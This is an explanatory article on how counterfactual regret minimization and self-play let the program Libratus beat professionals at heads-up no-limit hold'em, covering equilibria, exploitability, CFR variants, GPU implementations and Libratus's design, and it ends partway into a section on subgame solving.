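# Regret minimization and self-play in no-limit poker: what Libratus showed and why more players are harder

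## No-limit poker as a problem of hidden information

No-limit Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker, a card game in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialise in the two-player version, and won. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to learn its strategy by playing simulated hands against itself, without records of human play. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) call the two-player game the leading benchmark for imperfect-information games, in which some facts, such as the opponent's cards, are hidden from a player.

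Programs mastered chess, Go and checkers before poker. In those games both players see the whole position, but poker has hidden cards, which held programs back because they change what it means to play well. Size alone does not explain the delay. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) notes that the smallest form of poker that people play competitively has fewer possible positions than checkers. Yet the first meaningful match win by a program over poker professionals came 17 years after a checkers program first took a game from the world champion.

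### The rules

*A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player* (Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, 2008) sets out the rules of the two-player game, called "heads-up", in the form that research programs use. Before the deal, one player puts a small forced bet, the small blind, into the pot, and the other puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards from an ordinary deck of 52, and a first round of betting follows. Three shared cards go face up on the table (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step, for four rounds in all.

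A player who faces a bet can fold, which gives up the pot; call, which matches the bet; or raise, which matches it and adds more. A player who faces no bet can check, which passes the turn without betting, or bet. If neither player folds, both show their cards after the last round. Each makes the best five-card hand they can from their two private cards and the five shared cards, and the better hand wins the pot. Equal hands split it.

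In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips, subject to a minimum. Research matches usually reset both players to the same fixed number of chips before each hand, so that every hand is a new instance of the same game. The players also swap seats after each hand, because the small blind, who is also the dealer, has the advantage of acting last in three of the four rounds and so sees the opponent's action before choosing their own.

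### Information sets and strategies

A player with two kings at the start of a hand could be in any of 1,225 situations, one for each pair of cards the opponent might hold. The player cannot tell them apart and has to act the same way in all of them. Game theorists call such a group an information set. Under the definition Bowling and colleagues use, a strategy gives a probability for each available action at every information set, including those with hands the player never receives and bets the opponent never makes.

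Two-player poker is also zero-sum, since one player wins whatever the other loses (as long as no casino takes a cut). The standard notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one. In poker, equilibrium strategies involve choosing some actions at random, and a single bet on the last round shows why.

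### Why a poker strategy has to mix its actions

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips after the river card. One player, the bettor, holds either the best possible hand or a worthless one, and knows which. The other, the caller, has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor may check or bet 100. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse the general form of this situation in *The Endgame in Poker*.

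A player who calls wins 200 (the pot plus the bet) if the bettor was bluffing and loses 100 otherwise. If a fraction *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average, while folding earns 0. These are equal at *q* = 1/3, and the caller can exploit any other bluffing frequency by always calling when the bettor bluffs more often than that and always folding when the bettor bluffs less often.

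A bettor who holds nothing earns 0 by checking. A bluff wins the 100 in the pot if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls, so it breaks even when the caller folds half the time. If the caller folded more often, the bettor would profit from bluffing with every weak hand, and if the caller folded less often, bluffing would lose money on average. At equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between their two options.

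Suppose the bettor holds the best hand half the time. Betting every strong hand and half of the weak ones then makes one bet in three a bluff. To show the gain from mixing, the table gives the bettor's average winnings from this point on, counting the pot as money to be won.

| Bettor's strategy | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 100 |
| Bluffs with every weak hand | 100 | 50 |
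| Bluffs with half of the weak hands | 75 | 75 |

A bettor who always bluffs or never bluffs earns only 50 once the caller notices. Mixing the two earns 75 against any caller. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player bluffs. This has no parallel in chess, where a good move stays good even if the opponent can predict it.

The same two equations cover other bet sizes. For a bet of *b* into a pot of *p*, bluffs should make up *b*/(*p* + 2*b*) of the bets, and the caller should fold with probability *b*/(*p* + *b*). For a half-pot bet, one bet in four should be a bluff, and the caller should fold one time in three. These formulas don't apply if the bettor holds the best hand often enough (two times in three or more, for a pot-sized bet). In that case, even bluffing with every weak hand leaves too few bluffs to justify a call, so the caller should always fold.

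### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state this property in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, their paper on Pluribus, a later program for six-player tables.

If the dealer wins *v* per hand on average at equilibrium, the other player loses *v*. By the definition of equilibrium, the other player cannot average better than −*v* by changing strategy while the dealer's strategy stays the same. Since the dealer wins whatever the other player loses, the dealer averages at least *v* against any opponent. By the same argument, an equilibrium player in the other seat loses at most *v* per hand on average. Over equal numbers of hands in both seats, the equilibrium player therefore averages at least *v*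 − *v* = 0. The argument requires that there be only two players, because with a third, one opponent's losses may go to the other opponent.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same *v*, so it does not matter which one a player has found, or whether the opponent has found a different one. For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues calculated that *v* is between 0.0877 and 0.0897 of a big blind per hand. Even a perfect player would lose steadily if always seated opposite the dealer, so fair matches rotate the seats.

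A strategy that cannot lose on average may not win either. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which ties on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit because many errors lose money even when the opponent doesn't try to exploit them. In the example above, a bettor who checks the best hand wins the 100 in the pot, but betting it against an equilibrium caller would have won 150 on average. All of an equilibrium player's profit comes from opponents' mistakes of this kind.

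The balanced bettor gains nothing extra from some other mistakes. A caller who always folds loses no more than a perfect caller would, as the bottom row of the table shows. The bettor could exploit this habit by bluffing with every weak hand and collect 100 instead of 75, but would risk dropping to 50 if the caller noticed. Brown and Sandholm largely kept this kind of opponent modelling out of Libratus because of that risk. Research on it continues in small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that uses the history of earlier hands to find an opponent's weaknesses. In Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which use decks of three and six cards, the agent made significant gains against deliberately flawed opponents and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies.

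### Measuring distance from equilibrium

No program plays an exact equilibrium of full-scale hold'em, so researchers need a measure of how far a strategy falls short. Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does, on average, against its worst-case opponent than an exact equilibrium strategy does against its own. In the table, never bluffing and always bluffing both average 50 chips a hand in the worst case, compared with 75 for the equilibrium, so each is exploitable for 25 chips a hand. Unlike a human, the worst-case opponent makes no errors and knows the strategy completely, though it doesn't know the player's cards or the outcome of the strategy's random choices.

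Exploitability and match results are both usually measured in mbb/game, or thousandths of a big blind per hand. Ten mbb/game equal one big blind per 100 hands. With a big blind of $100, a player who wins 50 mbb/game earns $5 a hand. Bowling and colleagues cite 50 mbb/game as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. Swings from luck are far larger than these margins. The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so even a match of 100,000 hands measures a player's true win rate only to within about 31 mbb/game either way.

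Match results and exploitability can also differ widely. Bowling and colleagues played older limit hold'em programs against their own near-equilibrium program, Cepheus, whose exploitability is below 1 mbb/game. Hyperborean 2009, a competition entry from the University of Alberta, lost to Cepheus by only 19 mbb/game, but its exploitability was 441 mbb/game. An opponent who knew its weaknesses could have won more than twenty times as much from it as Cepheus did. Three claims about a poker program should therefore be kept separate: that it beats people, that it is close to an equilibrium, and that nobody can beat it. A long winning record supports the first claim but is rather weak evidence for the other two.

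### Why part of a poker game cannot be solved alone

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, stops before the end of the game, and estimates the value of each position it has reached, assuming both sides play well from there. If the estimates are accurate, the best move follows from them. In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show that this method fails when information is hidden.

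In their variant of rock-paper-scissors, Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret, and Player 2 then chooses. Suppose Player 1 searches one move ahead, assuming that Player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy of choosing each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth 0, so playing rock every time looks as good as any other strategy. But Player 2 could respond to constant rock by always playing paper, which would make rock worth −1. The value of the position after Player 1 chooses rock therefore depends on how often Player 1 would have chosen paper or scissors instead.

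Knowing the exact equilibrium values is not enough to recover the equilibrium strategy, even with a rule that chooses equally among tied options. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is now 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Against that mixture, rock earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0, and paper and scissors also earn 0. The search again returns three zeros, which do not determine the equilibrium probabilities, and the tie-breaking rule would wrongly play each option a third of the time.

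Poker has the same difficulty looking backward. The bettor in the earlier example bluffed with half of the weak hands because strong and weak hands were equally common. If only a quarter of the hands were strong, the right rate would be one weak hand in six. How common strong hands are on the river depends on which hands the bettor would have folded, called or raised with in the three earlier rounds. Ferguson and Ferguson call this probability "an extraordinarily complex entity" and remark that it would be surprising if both players arrived at the same figure. Correct play on the last round therefore depends on what the player would have done earlier with cards they do not hold. A program that works out a late part of the hand in isolation must make assumptions about those earlier decisions, and an opponent can profit by making them false.

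### The size of the game, and why researchers chose two players

If the parts of a game depend on one another, the direct remedy is to solve the whole game at once. This is barely possible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹³ decision points by Brown and Sandholm's count, and impossible for no-limit, which has about 10¹⁶¹. They note that a computer could not pass through the no-limit game even once.

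These figures go back to exact counts in Johanson's *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013), but they were counted differently. In the limit hold'em figure, 1.38 × 10¹³, hands that differ only in the names of the suits count as the same hand, while in the no-limit figure, 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹, they count separately. Counted the same way as limit, the no-limit game has 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ information sets, which hardly narrows the gap. Johanson estimated that solving limit hold'em with a standard version of the self-play algorithm behind Libratus would take 523 terabytes of memory, and that the no-limit game would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

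Most of that size comes from the number of possible bet sizes. The game has blinds of $50 and $100, gives each player $20,000, and allows bets of any whole number of dollars. Johanson also counted a version with blinds of $1 and $2 and $400 per player. Each player still starts with 200 big blinds but has far fewer bet sizes to choose from, and the count falls to 1.4 × 10⁴⁸. More than a hundred of the 161 orders of magnitude therefore come from distinctions that hardly matter to good play, such as betting $101 instead of $100. This gave researchers reason to hope that a much smaller game, with most of the bet sizes left out, could stand in for the real one.

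The restriction to two players had a practical motive as well as the theoretical one. According to Brown and Sandholm, it rules out collusion and prevents what they call kingmaker scenarios, in which a bad player loses so heavily to a mediocre one that the mediocre player comes out ahead of better players. A long enough match between two players has a clear winner.

The two-player game is still the standard test. Mohammadpour, Sokota and colleagues (2026), in *A Regularization-Based Approach to Public Belief State Search for Adversarial Games*, call it "the most well-benchmarked problem in the literature". *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) introduces a public service for testing poker programs. The service starts with only two-player no-limit hold'em, although the opponent program it supplies can play against more players.

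## How counterfactual regret minimization works

Libratus learned its strategy with a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm. Two simulated players begin by acting at random and play each other repeatedly. After each round, they shift towards the actions that would have earned them more. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The core of CFR is a learning rule called regret matching, which it applies separately at every information set.

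### Regret matching in a single decision

Suppose two players each stake a dollar on rock-paper-scissors, and one loses by playing rock against paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so rock did $1 worse than paper and $2 worse than scissors. These differences are the player's regrets for paper and scissors. The regret for rock is 0. Regret matching picks the next action at random in proportion to the regrets, so the player chooses rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

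In the next round the player draws scissors, the opponent plays rock, and the player loses again. Rock would have tied and paper would have won, so this round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives totals of 1, 3 and 2, so the player next chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The example comes from Neller and Lanctot's *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013), which credits the rule to Hart and Mas-Colell (2000).

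An action's total regret becomes negative when that action would have done worse than the player's actual choices. Regret matching gives such actions probability 0. If no action has positive total regret, it gives all actions equal probability.

Always playing the most regretted action would be simpler, but an opponent could predict it. Neller and Lanctot warn that an opponent who knows regret matching could also do the same calculations, predict each mixture and exploit it. But the loss per round shrinks toward zero in the long run, because regret matching drives average regret to zero against any sequence of opposing choices. Whatever the opponent plays, the results of always choosing rock, always choosing paper and always choosing scissors add up to zero, so at least one of the three would have at least broken even. A player with almost no average regret therefore loses almost nothing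 per round.

### Regret in the middle of a hand

A hand of poker is a series of decisions. In principle, regret matching could handle it by treating each complete plan for the game as one action. In Kuhn poker, the three-card game, each player has six information sets with two actions each, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 plans. But the number doubles with each additional information set of this kind, and a player with 100 of them has about 10³⁰ plans.

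CFR avoids this list by keeping regrets for single actions at each information set. The difficulty is to say what an action in the middle of a hand is worth, since that depends on how everyone played before and will play afterwards. For this purpose Zinkevich and colleagues defined a new quantity, the counterfactual value. For a player at information set *I*, it is

*v*(*I*) = Σ *w*(*h*) × *p*(*h*, *z*) × *u*(*z*)

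The sum runs over every situation *h* in the information set and every ending *z* the hand can reach from there. The player's winnings at *z* are *u*(*z*), and *p*(*h*, *z*) is the probability of getting from *h* to *z* if everyone follows their current strategies. The weight *w*(*h*) is the probability that the cards and the other players' choices would lead to *h* if the player always chose the actions that lead there. The value is called "counterfactual" because of this assumption about the player's choices.

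The counterfactual regret for action *a* is then

*r*(*I*, *a*) = *v*(*I*, *a*) − *v*(*I*)

where *v*(*I*, *a*) is the value if the player always chooses *a* at this information set and changes nothing else. CFR adds up these regrets over all iterations and applies regret matching to the totals.

The weight leaves out the player's own choices so that the program can learn about situations its current strategy avoids. Suppose that strategy always folds a pair of fives before the flop. If the player's own choices counted, every later decision with fives would have weight zero, and the program could never learn that it plays them well enough after the flop to make folding a mistake. The other players' choices do count, because a poor action loses little on average in a situation that opponents rarely allow. Their choices also determine how common strong hands are at a given point in the betting.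 CFR calculates that frequency from the opponent's current strategy and updates it whenever the strategy changes.

### One iteration worked through

The river example from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. A player who is strong half the time can bet 100 into a pot of 100. The game has three information sets: the bettor with a strong hand, the bettor with a weak hand, and the caller facing a bet. On the first iteration there are no regrets yet, so both players choose each action half the time.

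The program first works forward through the game to find the weights. The bettor has a strong or a weak hand with probability 1/2 each, so both of the bettor's information sets have weight 1/2. The caller faces a bet from a strong hand with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same is true for a weak hand.

It then works backward from the endings to find what each action is worth:

- With a strong hand, betting wins 200 if the caller calls and 100 otherwise, for an average of 150. Checking wins 100. The current half-and-half mixture earns 125.
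- With a weak hand, betting loses 100 or wins 100, for an average of 0. Checking also earns 0.
- Calling loses 100 to a strong hand and wins 200 from a weak one. After weighting, that makes 1/4 × (−100) + 1/4 × 200 = 25. Folding is worth 0, and the mixture 12.5.

With a strong hand, the regret for betting is 1/2 × (150 − 125) = 12.5, and the regret for checking is −12.5. With a weak hand, both regrets are 0. The caller's regret is 12.5 for calling and −12.5 for folding.

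Regret matching turns these numbers into the strategies for the second iteration. The bettor now bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones, which happens to be the equilibrium strategy. But the caller now calls every time, so bluffing loses money. The second iteration therefore gives bluffing a regret of −25, and in the third the bettor stops bluffing.

For each action at each information set, a program stores only the total regret and a running sum for the average strategy. Memory therefore grows with the number of information sets. Earlier methods based on linear programming used memory proportional to the number of game states, which is far larger in poker because each information set contains many states.

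### Why small local regrets are enough

CFR reduces regret at one information set at a time, while an equilibrium concerns the whole strategy. A player's average overall regret is how much more per hand the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned than the strategies the player used. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this regret is at most the sum of the average local regrets. Each information set adds the average regret of the action with the highest regret there, or zero if no action has positive regret.

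The proof, which Zinkevich and colleagues give in the full version of the paper, works backward from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, there are no later choices to improve, so the local regret is the whole regret. One decision earlier, the most the player could have gained is the local regret there plus the gains available at the information sets that can follow. Repeating this step back to the first decision adds up the local regrets over the whole game. The argument assumes that players never forget their own cards or past actions. Each later information set can therefore follow from only one choice, so the sum counts it only once.

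Zinkevich and colleagues also showed how quickly regret matching shrinks the sum. After *T* iterations, the average overall regret is at most

Δ × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

where Δ is the gap between the player's largest and smallest possible payoffs, *N* is the number of the player's information sets, and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many iterations.

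The guarantee is very loose. For the bettor in the example, Δ is 300 chips, and *N* and *A* are both 2. After 20 iterations, the upper bound on average regret is 190 chips, but the actual figure is 5.5. The bound would fall to that level only after about 24,000 iterations. For poker, Zinkevich and colleagues derived a tighter bound that does not grow when a program distinguishes between more hands, because the probabilities of the possible deals add up to 1.

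### From low regret to an equilibrium

Suppose two players in a zero-sum game each finish with an average regret of at most *e*. If Player 1 won an average of *m* per hand, Player 2 won an average of −*m*.

Because Player 1's regret is at most *e*, no fixed strategy would have averaged more than *m* + *e* against the strategies that Player 2 used. A fixed strategy earns the same average result against those strategies one after another as it does against their average. So no strategy can earn more than *m* + *e* against Player 2's average strategy.

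By the same reasoning, Player 2 can earn at most −*m* + *e* against Player 1's average strategy. Since Player 1 wins whatever Player 2 loses, Player 1 earns at least *m* − *e* with that strategy against any opponent.

If both players use their average strategies, Player 1 earns at least *m* − *e* and could get at most *m* + *e* by switching. The same holds for Player 2, so neither player can gain more than 2*e* by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a 2*e*-equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues treat this result as well known, and *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Waugh (2009). The proof treats one player's losses as the other's winnings, which isn't possible with three or more players.

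The proof applies only to the average strategies. The latest strategies may never converge, as 20 iterations of the example illustrate. The example's equilibrium is to bluff with 50% of weak hands and call 50% of bets.

| Iteration | Weak hands bet, latest | Weak hands bet, average | Bets called, latest | Bets called, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 55% |
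| 10 | 100% | 47% | 0% | 28% |
| 15 | 100% | 64% | 100% | 46% |
| 20 | 0% | 57% | 100% | 60% |

The players' strategies cycle. When the caller folds too much, the bettor learns to bluff, the caller then learns to call, and the bettor stops bluffing. At iteration 20 the bettor never bluffs and the caller always calls, and each of these strategies is exploitable for 25 chips a hand. The average strategies are exploitable for only 4.9 and 4.8 chips. These add up to 9.7, which equals the sum of the players' average regrets (5.5 for the bettor and 4.2 for the caller) because *m* cancels out when the two regrets are added.

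CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy across iterations, not the latest one. Neller and Lanctot call this the most misunderstood point about CFR. Some programs play the latest strategy anyway and give up the guarantee. In the supplement to their Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm explain that Pluribus played the final iteration's strategy when it searched during a hand, because the average still gives some probability to poor actions from early iterations. They accepted that this might make Pluribus more exploitable.

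In a game with several decisions, CFR computes the average strategy by weighting each iteration's strategy by the player's own probability of reaching the information set, whereas it weights regrets by everyone else's probabilities. Suppose that on one iteration a player reaches an information set 90% of the time and folds there, and on another reaches it 10% of the time and calls. The correct average is to fold 90% of the time, because a player who switched evenly between the two strategies would fold in 90% of the hands that reached that point.

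### Sampling part of the game

Basic CFR visits every game state on every iteration, which Zinkevich and colleagues already found too slow for poker. Their largest test used an abstraction of two-player limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game that merged similar hands into ten groups on each betting round. It still had 1.65 trillion states. For each iteration, the program drew one deal at random and updated only the information sets that deal could reach. An iteration then visited 18,496 states, about one in every 90 million.

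Sampling makes each iteration less informative, so more are needed. Zinkevich and colleagues' analysis implies that the same guarantee takes roughly 10,000 times as many iterations in this abstraction, but sampling still reduces total computation by a factor of several thousand. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, since an unlucky run of deals could skew the results.

CFR solved an abstraction about a hundred times larger than any solved by earlier methods. The program ran two billion sampled iterations in under 14 days on four processors, and its strategy was then exploitable for 2.2 mbb/game within the abstraction. After a tenth of those iterations, its exploitability was already below 13 mbb/game, though the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. These exploitability figures apply only to the abstract game. An opponent in real hold'em could also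 exploit whatever the abstraction left out.

Later versions, known as Monte Carlo CFR, sample players' actions as well as cards. Pluribus used a form called external sampling. In the two-player version, one player learns on each pass through the game. The program tries every action at that player's decisions, but randomly draws a single outcome for each card and each opponent action. It then adds the difference between an action's result and the average result to that action's total regret. The difference doesn't need to be multiplied by a weight, because likely situations already come up more often in the sample.

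### Giving later iterations more weight

Plain CFR is slow partly because it counts early results as heavily as recent ones. An action that did badly early on can build up a large negative regret total, and later gains must offset that total before the player tries the action again. In the example, the caller was folding most of the time by iteration 4, so bluffing would have been profitable from then on. But bluffing had a total of −75 by then, and the bettor did not bluff again until iteration 7.

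CFR+, which Tammelin published in 2014, resets every negative total to zero after each iteration. With this change alone, the bettor in the example resumes bluffing at iteration 5. CFR+ also updates the players in turn, so the second player learns against the first player's new strategy, and it gives later iterations more weight in the average. Cepheus, the near-equilibrium program for limit hold'em, used CFR+.

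Linear CFR discounts old regrets too. After iteration *t*, it multiplies all totals by *t*/(*t* + 1). The factors from successive iterations largely cancel, so the first iteration counts once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. After 1,000 iterations, the random play of the first makes up about 1/500,000 of the total instead of 1/1,000. Brown and Sandholm report that this made convergence about three times faster in parts of two-player no-limit hold'em. For Pluribus, they applied the discount every ten minutes for the first 400 minutes of training. After that, the benefit no longer justified the time the multiplications took.

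Discounted CFR multiplies positive totals by *t*^α/(*t*^α + 1) and negative ones by *t*^β/(*t*^β + 1), where the programmer chooses α and β. Setting both to 1 gives linear CFR, and CFR+ corresponds to an infinite α and an infinitely negative β. Brown and Sandholm recommended α = 1.5 and β = 0, which halves negative totals on each iteration. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recounts that Brown and Sandholm found this setting consistently beat CFR+ when combined with turn-by-turn updates and an average that favours later iterations even more strongly.

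Another variant, predictive CFR+, predicts the next iteration's regrets. It assumes the opponent will not change much between iterations, so it adds the latest regrets to the totals a second time when it chooses the next strategy.

*GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) compared these rules on twelve games. The table shows some of the results, given as plain CFR's exploitability divided by each variant's after 1,000 iterations with alternating updates. The two hold'em games are small endgames that start on the turn or the river.

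| Game | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 7 | 3 | 28,000 |
| Battleship | 5 | 5 | 18,000 |
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game) | 37 | 53 | 230 |
| No-limit hold'em, river | 9 | 63 | 10 |
| No-limit hold'em, turn | 56 | 190 | 53 |

All three variants beat plain CFR in these games, but none was best in every game. Discounted CFR was the best of the three in both hold'em endgames but fell behind CFR+ in Kuhn poker. Predictive CFR+ and discounted CFR each came first in six of the twelve games. When both players updated at the same time instead, predictive CFR+ came first in eleven.

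The order of updates also made a large difference. Turn-by-turn updates gave lower exploitability in 44 of 48 comparisons. Each turn-by-turn iteration takes about twice as much work, but Li and Huang found that these updates were still better in 41 of the 48 after adjusting for this.

### Skipping hopeless actions

An action with a very negative total regret has probability 0 and will stay at 0 for some time. If a regret can rise by at most 10 per iteration, an action at −1,000 cannot return to play for at least 100 iterations. Exploring what could follow that action in the meantime is mostly wasted computation, so pruning methods skip these parts of the game and return to them later.

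In 95% of iterations after the first 200 minutes of training, Pluribus skipped actions whose total regret was below −300 million. In the other 5% it explored every action, so that one it had wrongly skipped could recover. It also stopped totals from falling below −310 million, so that no action fell too far to recover. It never skipped actions on the last betting round or actions that ended the hand immediately, because skipping those saves little. Brown and Sandholm suspect that their changes to the pruning method used in Libratus made training about twice as fast.

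Pruning also improved the strategy. On the second betting round, Pluribus's abstraction put an average of 6,434 information sets into each group, and the program had to play all the sets in a group the same way. Many of these sets arise only after actions that a good player would never take. With pruning, the program visited them only a twentieth as often, so it could fit each group's strategy to the situations that come up in strong play.

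More recent methods prune actions before CFR starts. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) use neural networks to estimate the best and worst case for each action, a technique they published in 2025. The program removes any action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case. They report that this can make CFR up to a hundred times faster.

### Parallel and GPU versions

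CFR has been slow to benefit from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that made large neural networks practical. GPUs are fast when they can do the same operation on many numbers at once, but a CFR iteration takes many small steps through a branching tree, and each step needs the result of another.

Kim and Sandholm dealt with this by rewriting CFR as a series of matrix operations that process one level of the tree at a time. They compared their GPU program with the ordinary CPU versions in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source library of games. The gain depended on the size of the game:

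- In the largest of four versions of Battleship, with 52 million positions, their program was about 4,100 times as fast as OpenSpiel's C++ code.
- In liar's dice, with 290,000 positions, it was only 1.5 times as fast.
- In Leduc hold'em it was about half as fast, and in Kuhn poker it was 360 times slower, because the cost of starting each GPU operation outweighed the tiny calculation.

Kim and Sandholm acknowledge that comparing a GPU with a CPU is not entirely fair. OpenSpiel was also a slow baseline. Li and Huang point out in their paper on real-time CFR that the GPU program is much slower than the best single-threaded CPU code for CFR.

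Their own real-time system splits the work between five CPU threads and a GPU on one desktop-class machine. In two-player no-limit hold'em, it ran 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast as a single thread on the flop, turn and river, and 2.3 times as fast before the flop. The game trees had up to a billion situations and stopped at the end of the current betting round, where a neural network estimated the value of the rest of the hand. An iteration after the flop took about 50 milliseconds, so about 100 fit into a five-second decision. The speedup is modest compared with the Battleship figure, but it was measured against a CFR program that already used pruning and discounting.

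*GPU-CFR*, published by Li and Huang in September 2026, ran 30 to 80 times as fast as Kim and Sandholm's earlier GPU program on eight games, using the same type of GPU. Because the shape of a game never changes between iterations, Li and Huang's program works out the full sequence of operations once, records it, and has the GPU replay the recording on each iteration. Most of the gain came from this reorganisation rather than the hardware, since the program was faster than Kim and Sandholm's GPU code on all eight games even when it ran on eight CPU threads.

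For a hold'em endgame that starts on the turn and has 83,040 information sets, the GPU ran 1,000 iterations in about 0.4 seconds. Building the game and preparing the recording took another 4.5 seconds, but a program that solves the same tree repeatedly needs to do this only once. LiteEFG, a fast open-source library that runs on a single CPU thread, took 102 seconds for the same 1,000 iterations. In Kuhn poker, however, LiteEFG was about 14 times as fast as the GPU.

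These programs solve games faster, but they keep the whole tree in memory, so they bring full no-limit hold'em no closer to a direct solution. They are most useful for endgames like those Libratus solved during play. Li and Huang tested one of these, a river endgame with 96,159 information sets and 36 million states. *GPU-CFR* took 13.9 seconds for 1,000 iterations, slightly longer than the 11.8 seconds of Kim and Sandholm's program. Almost all of that tree's states are endings, so the recording has few steps between decisions to speed up.

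## How Libratus was built

CFR cannot solve full no-limit hold'em because the game is too large, and a program cannot solve the end of a hand without assuming something about how the hand began. Libratus used three modules to handle these problems. The first solved a much smaller version of the game before the match. The second recalculated the later betting rounds in finer detail during play, using the precomputed results to estimate what each hand was worth to the opponent. The third ran in the background and filled gaps the professionals had found in the precomputed strategy.

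### A smaller game to solve in advance

The smaller game is an abstraction, and Brown and Sandholm call the strategy computed on it the blueprint. The abstraction left out most bet sizes and grouped similar hands. *Libratus*, their short paper for a 2017 demonstration, reports that these steps cut the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹².

A player in the full game may have nearly 20,000 possible actions, and the abstraction kept only a few. Most of its bets were simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm chose the sizes that earlier top programs had used most often in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. For the first few actions of a hand, an optimisation algorithm adjusted the sizes until no small change would improve them. The abstraction also gave the opponent more bet sizes than it gave Libratus, because a program can restrict its own bets but has to respond to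 whatever the opponent chooses. Each additional size made Libratus less likely to misinterpret an opponent's bet.

How Libratus merged hands depended on the betting round. In the table, a "hand" means a player's two private cards plus the shared cards, and hands that differ only in the names of the suits count once. The exact counts come from *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

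| Betting round | Different hands | Groups in the blueprint | Average hands per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 169 | 169 | 1 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,286,792 | 1 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2.5 million | 22 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 1.25 million | 1,943 |

A flush (five cards of one suit) with a king as its highest card plays almost the same as one with a queen, so treating them as one hand reduces computation with little effect on play. But Brown and Sandholm concede that such distinctions may decide who wins at the highest levels of play. On the turn and river, Libratus therefore used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth, never to choose its actions.

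The groups also leave out some information about earlier cards. A player who completed a flush on the turn and one who completed it on the river could fall into the same river group, although they would have played the turn differently. Leaving out this information frees memory for describing the current situation. The drawback, which Sandholm describes in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, is that several histories lead to the same group, and each pushes the group's strategy towards what would suit that history best.

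Libratus computed the blueprint with a sampled form of CFR that gradually stopped exploring bad actions. For about the last half of the iterations, it explored an action whose total regret *R* had fallen below a threshold *C* with probability

*K* / (*K* + *C* − *R*)

where *K* is a positive constant. An action exactly at the threshold is always explored, one that lies *K* below it half the time, and one that lies 9*K* below it a tenth of the time. A minimum probability kept every action in the sample. Brown and Sandholm found that this made the algorithm three times as fast. As with Pluribus, this pruning also eased the conflict within groups.

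The whole project took about 25 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). According to Brown and Sandholm, experiments and evaluation used about 13 million of these, the blueprint 6 million, and subgame solving and self-improvement about 3 million each. The blueprint and self-improvement calculations ran on 196 nodes of the Bridges supercomputer in Pittsburgh, which had about 25 terabytes of memory between them. During play, each game had 50 nodes for subgame solving. Brown's thesis slides, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, instead give 3 million core hours of training, costing about $100,000, and 1,200 cores during play. Strong play soon needed much less computing power. In 2018, Brown and colleagues described a program that ran on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory and beat two earlier top programs.

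### Why recalculating the end of a hand can backfire

A subgame in poker is everything that can still happen after a given sequence of bets and shared cards, including every pair of private cards either player might hold. Libratus began solving subgames on the turn, or earlier if no further bet or raise was possible.

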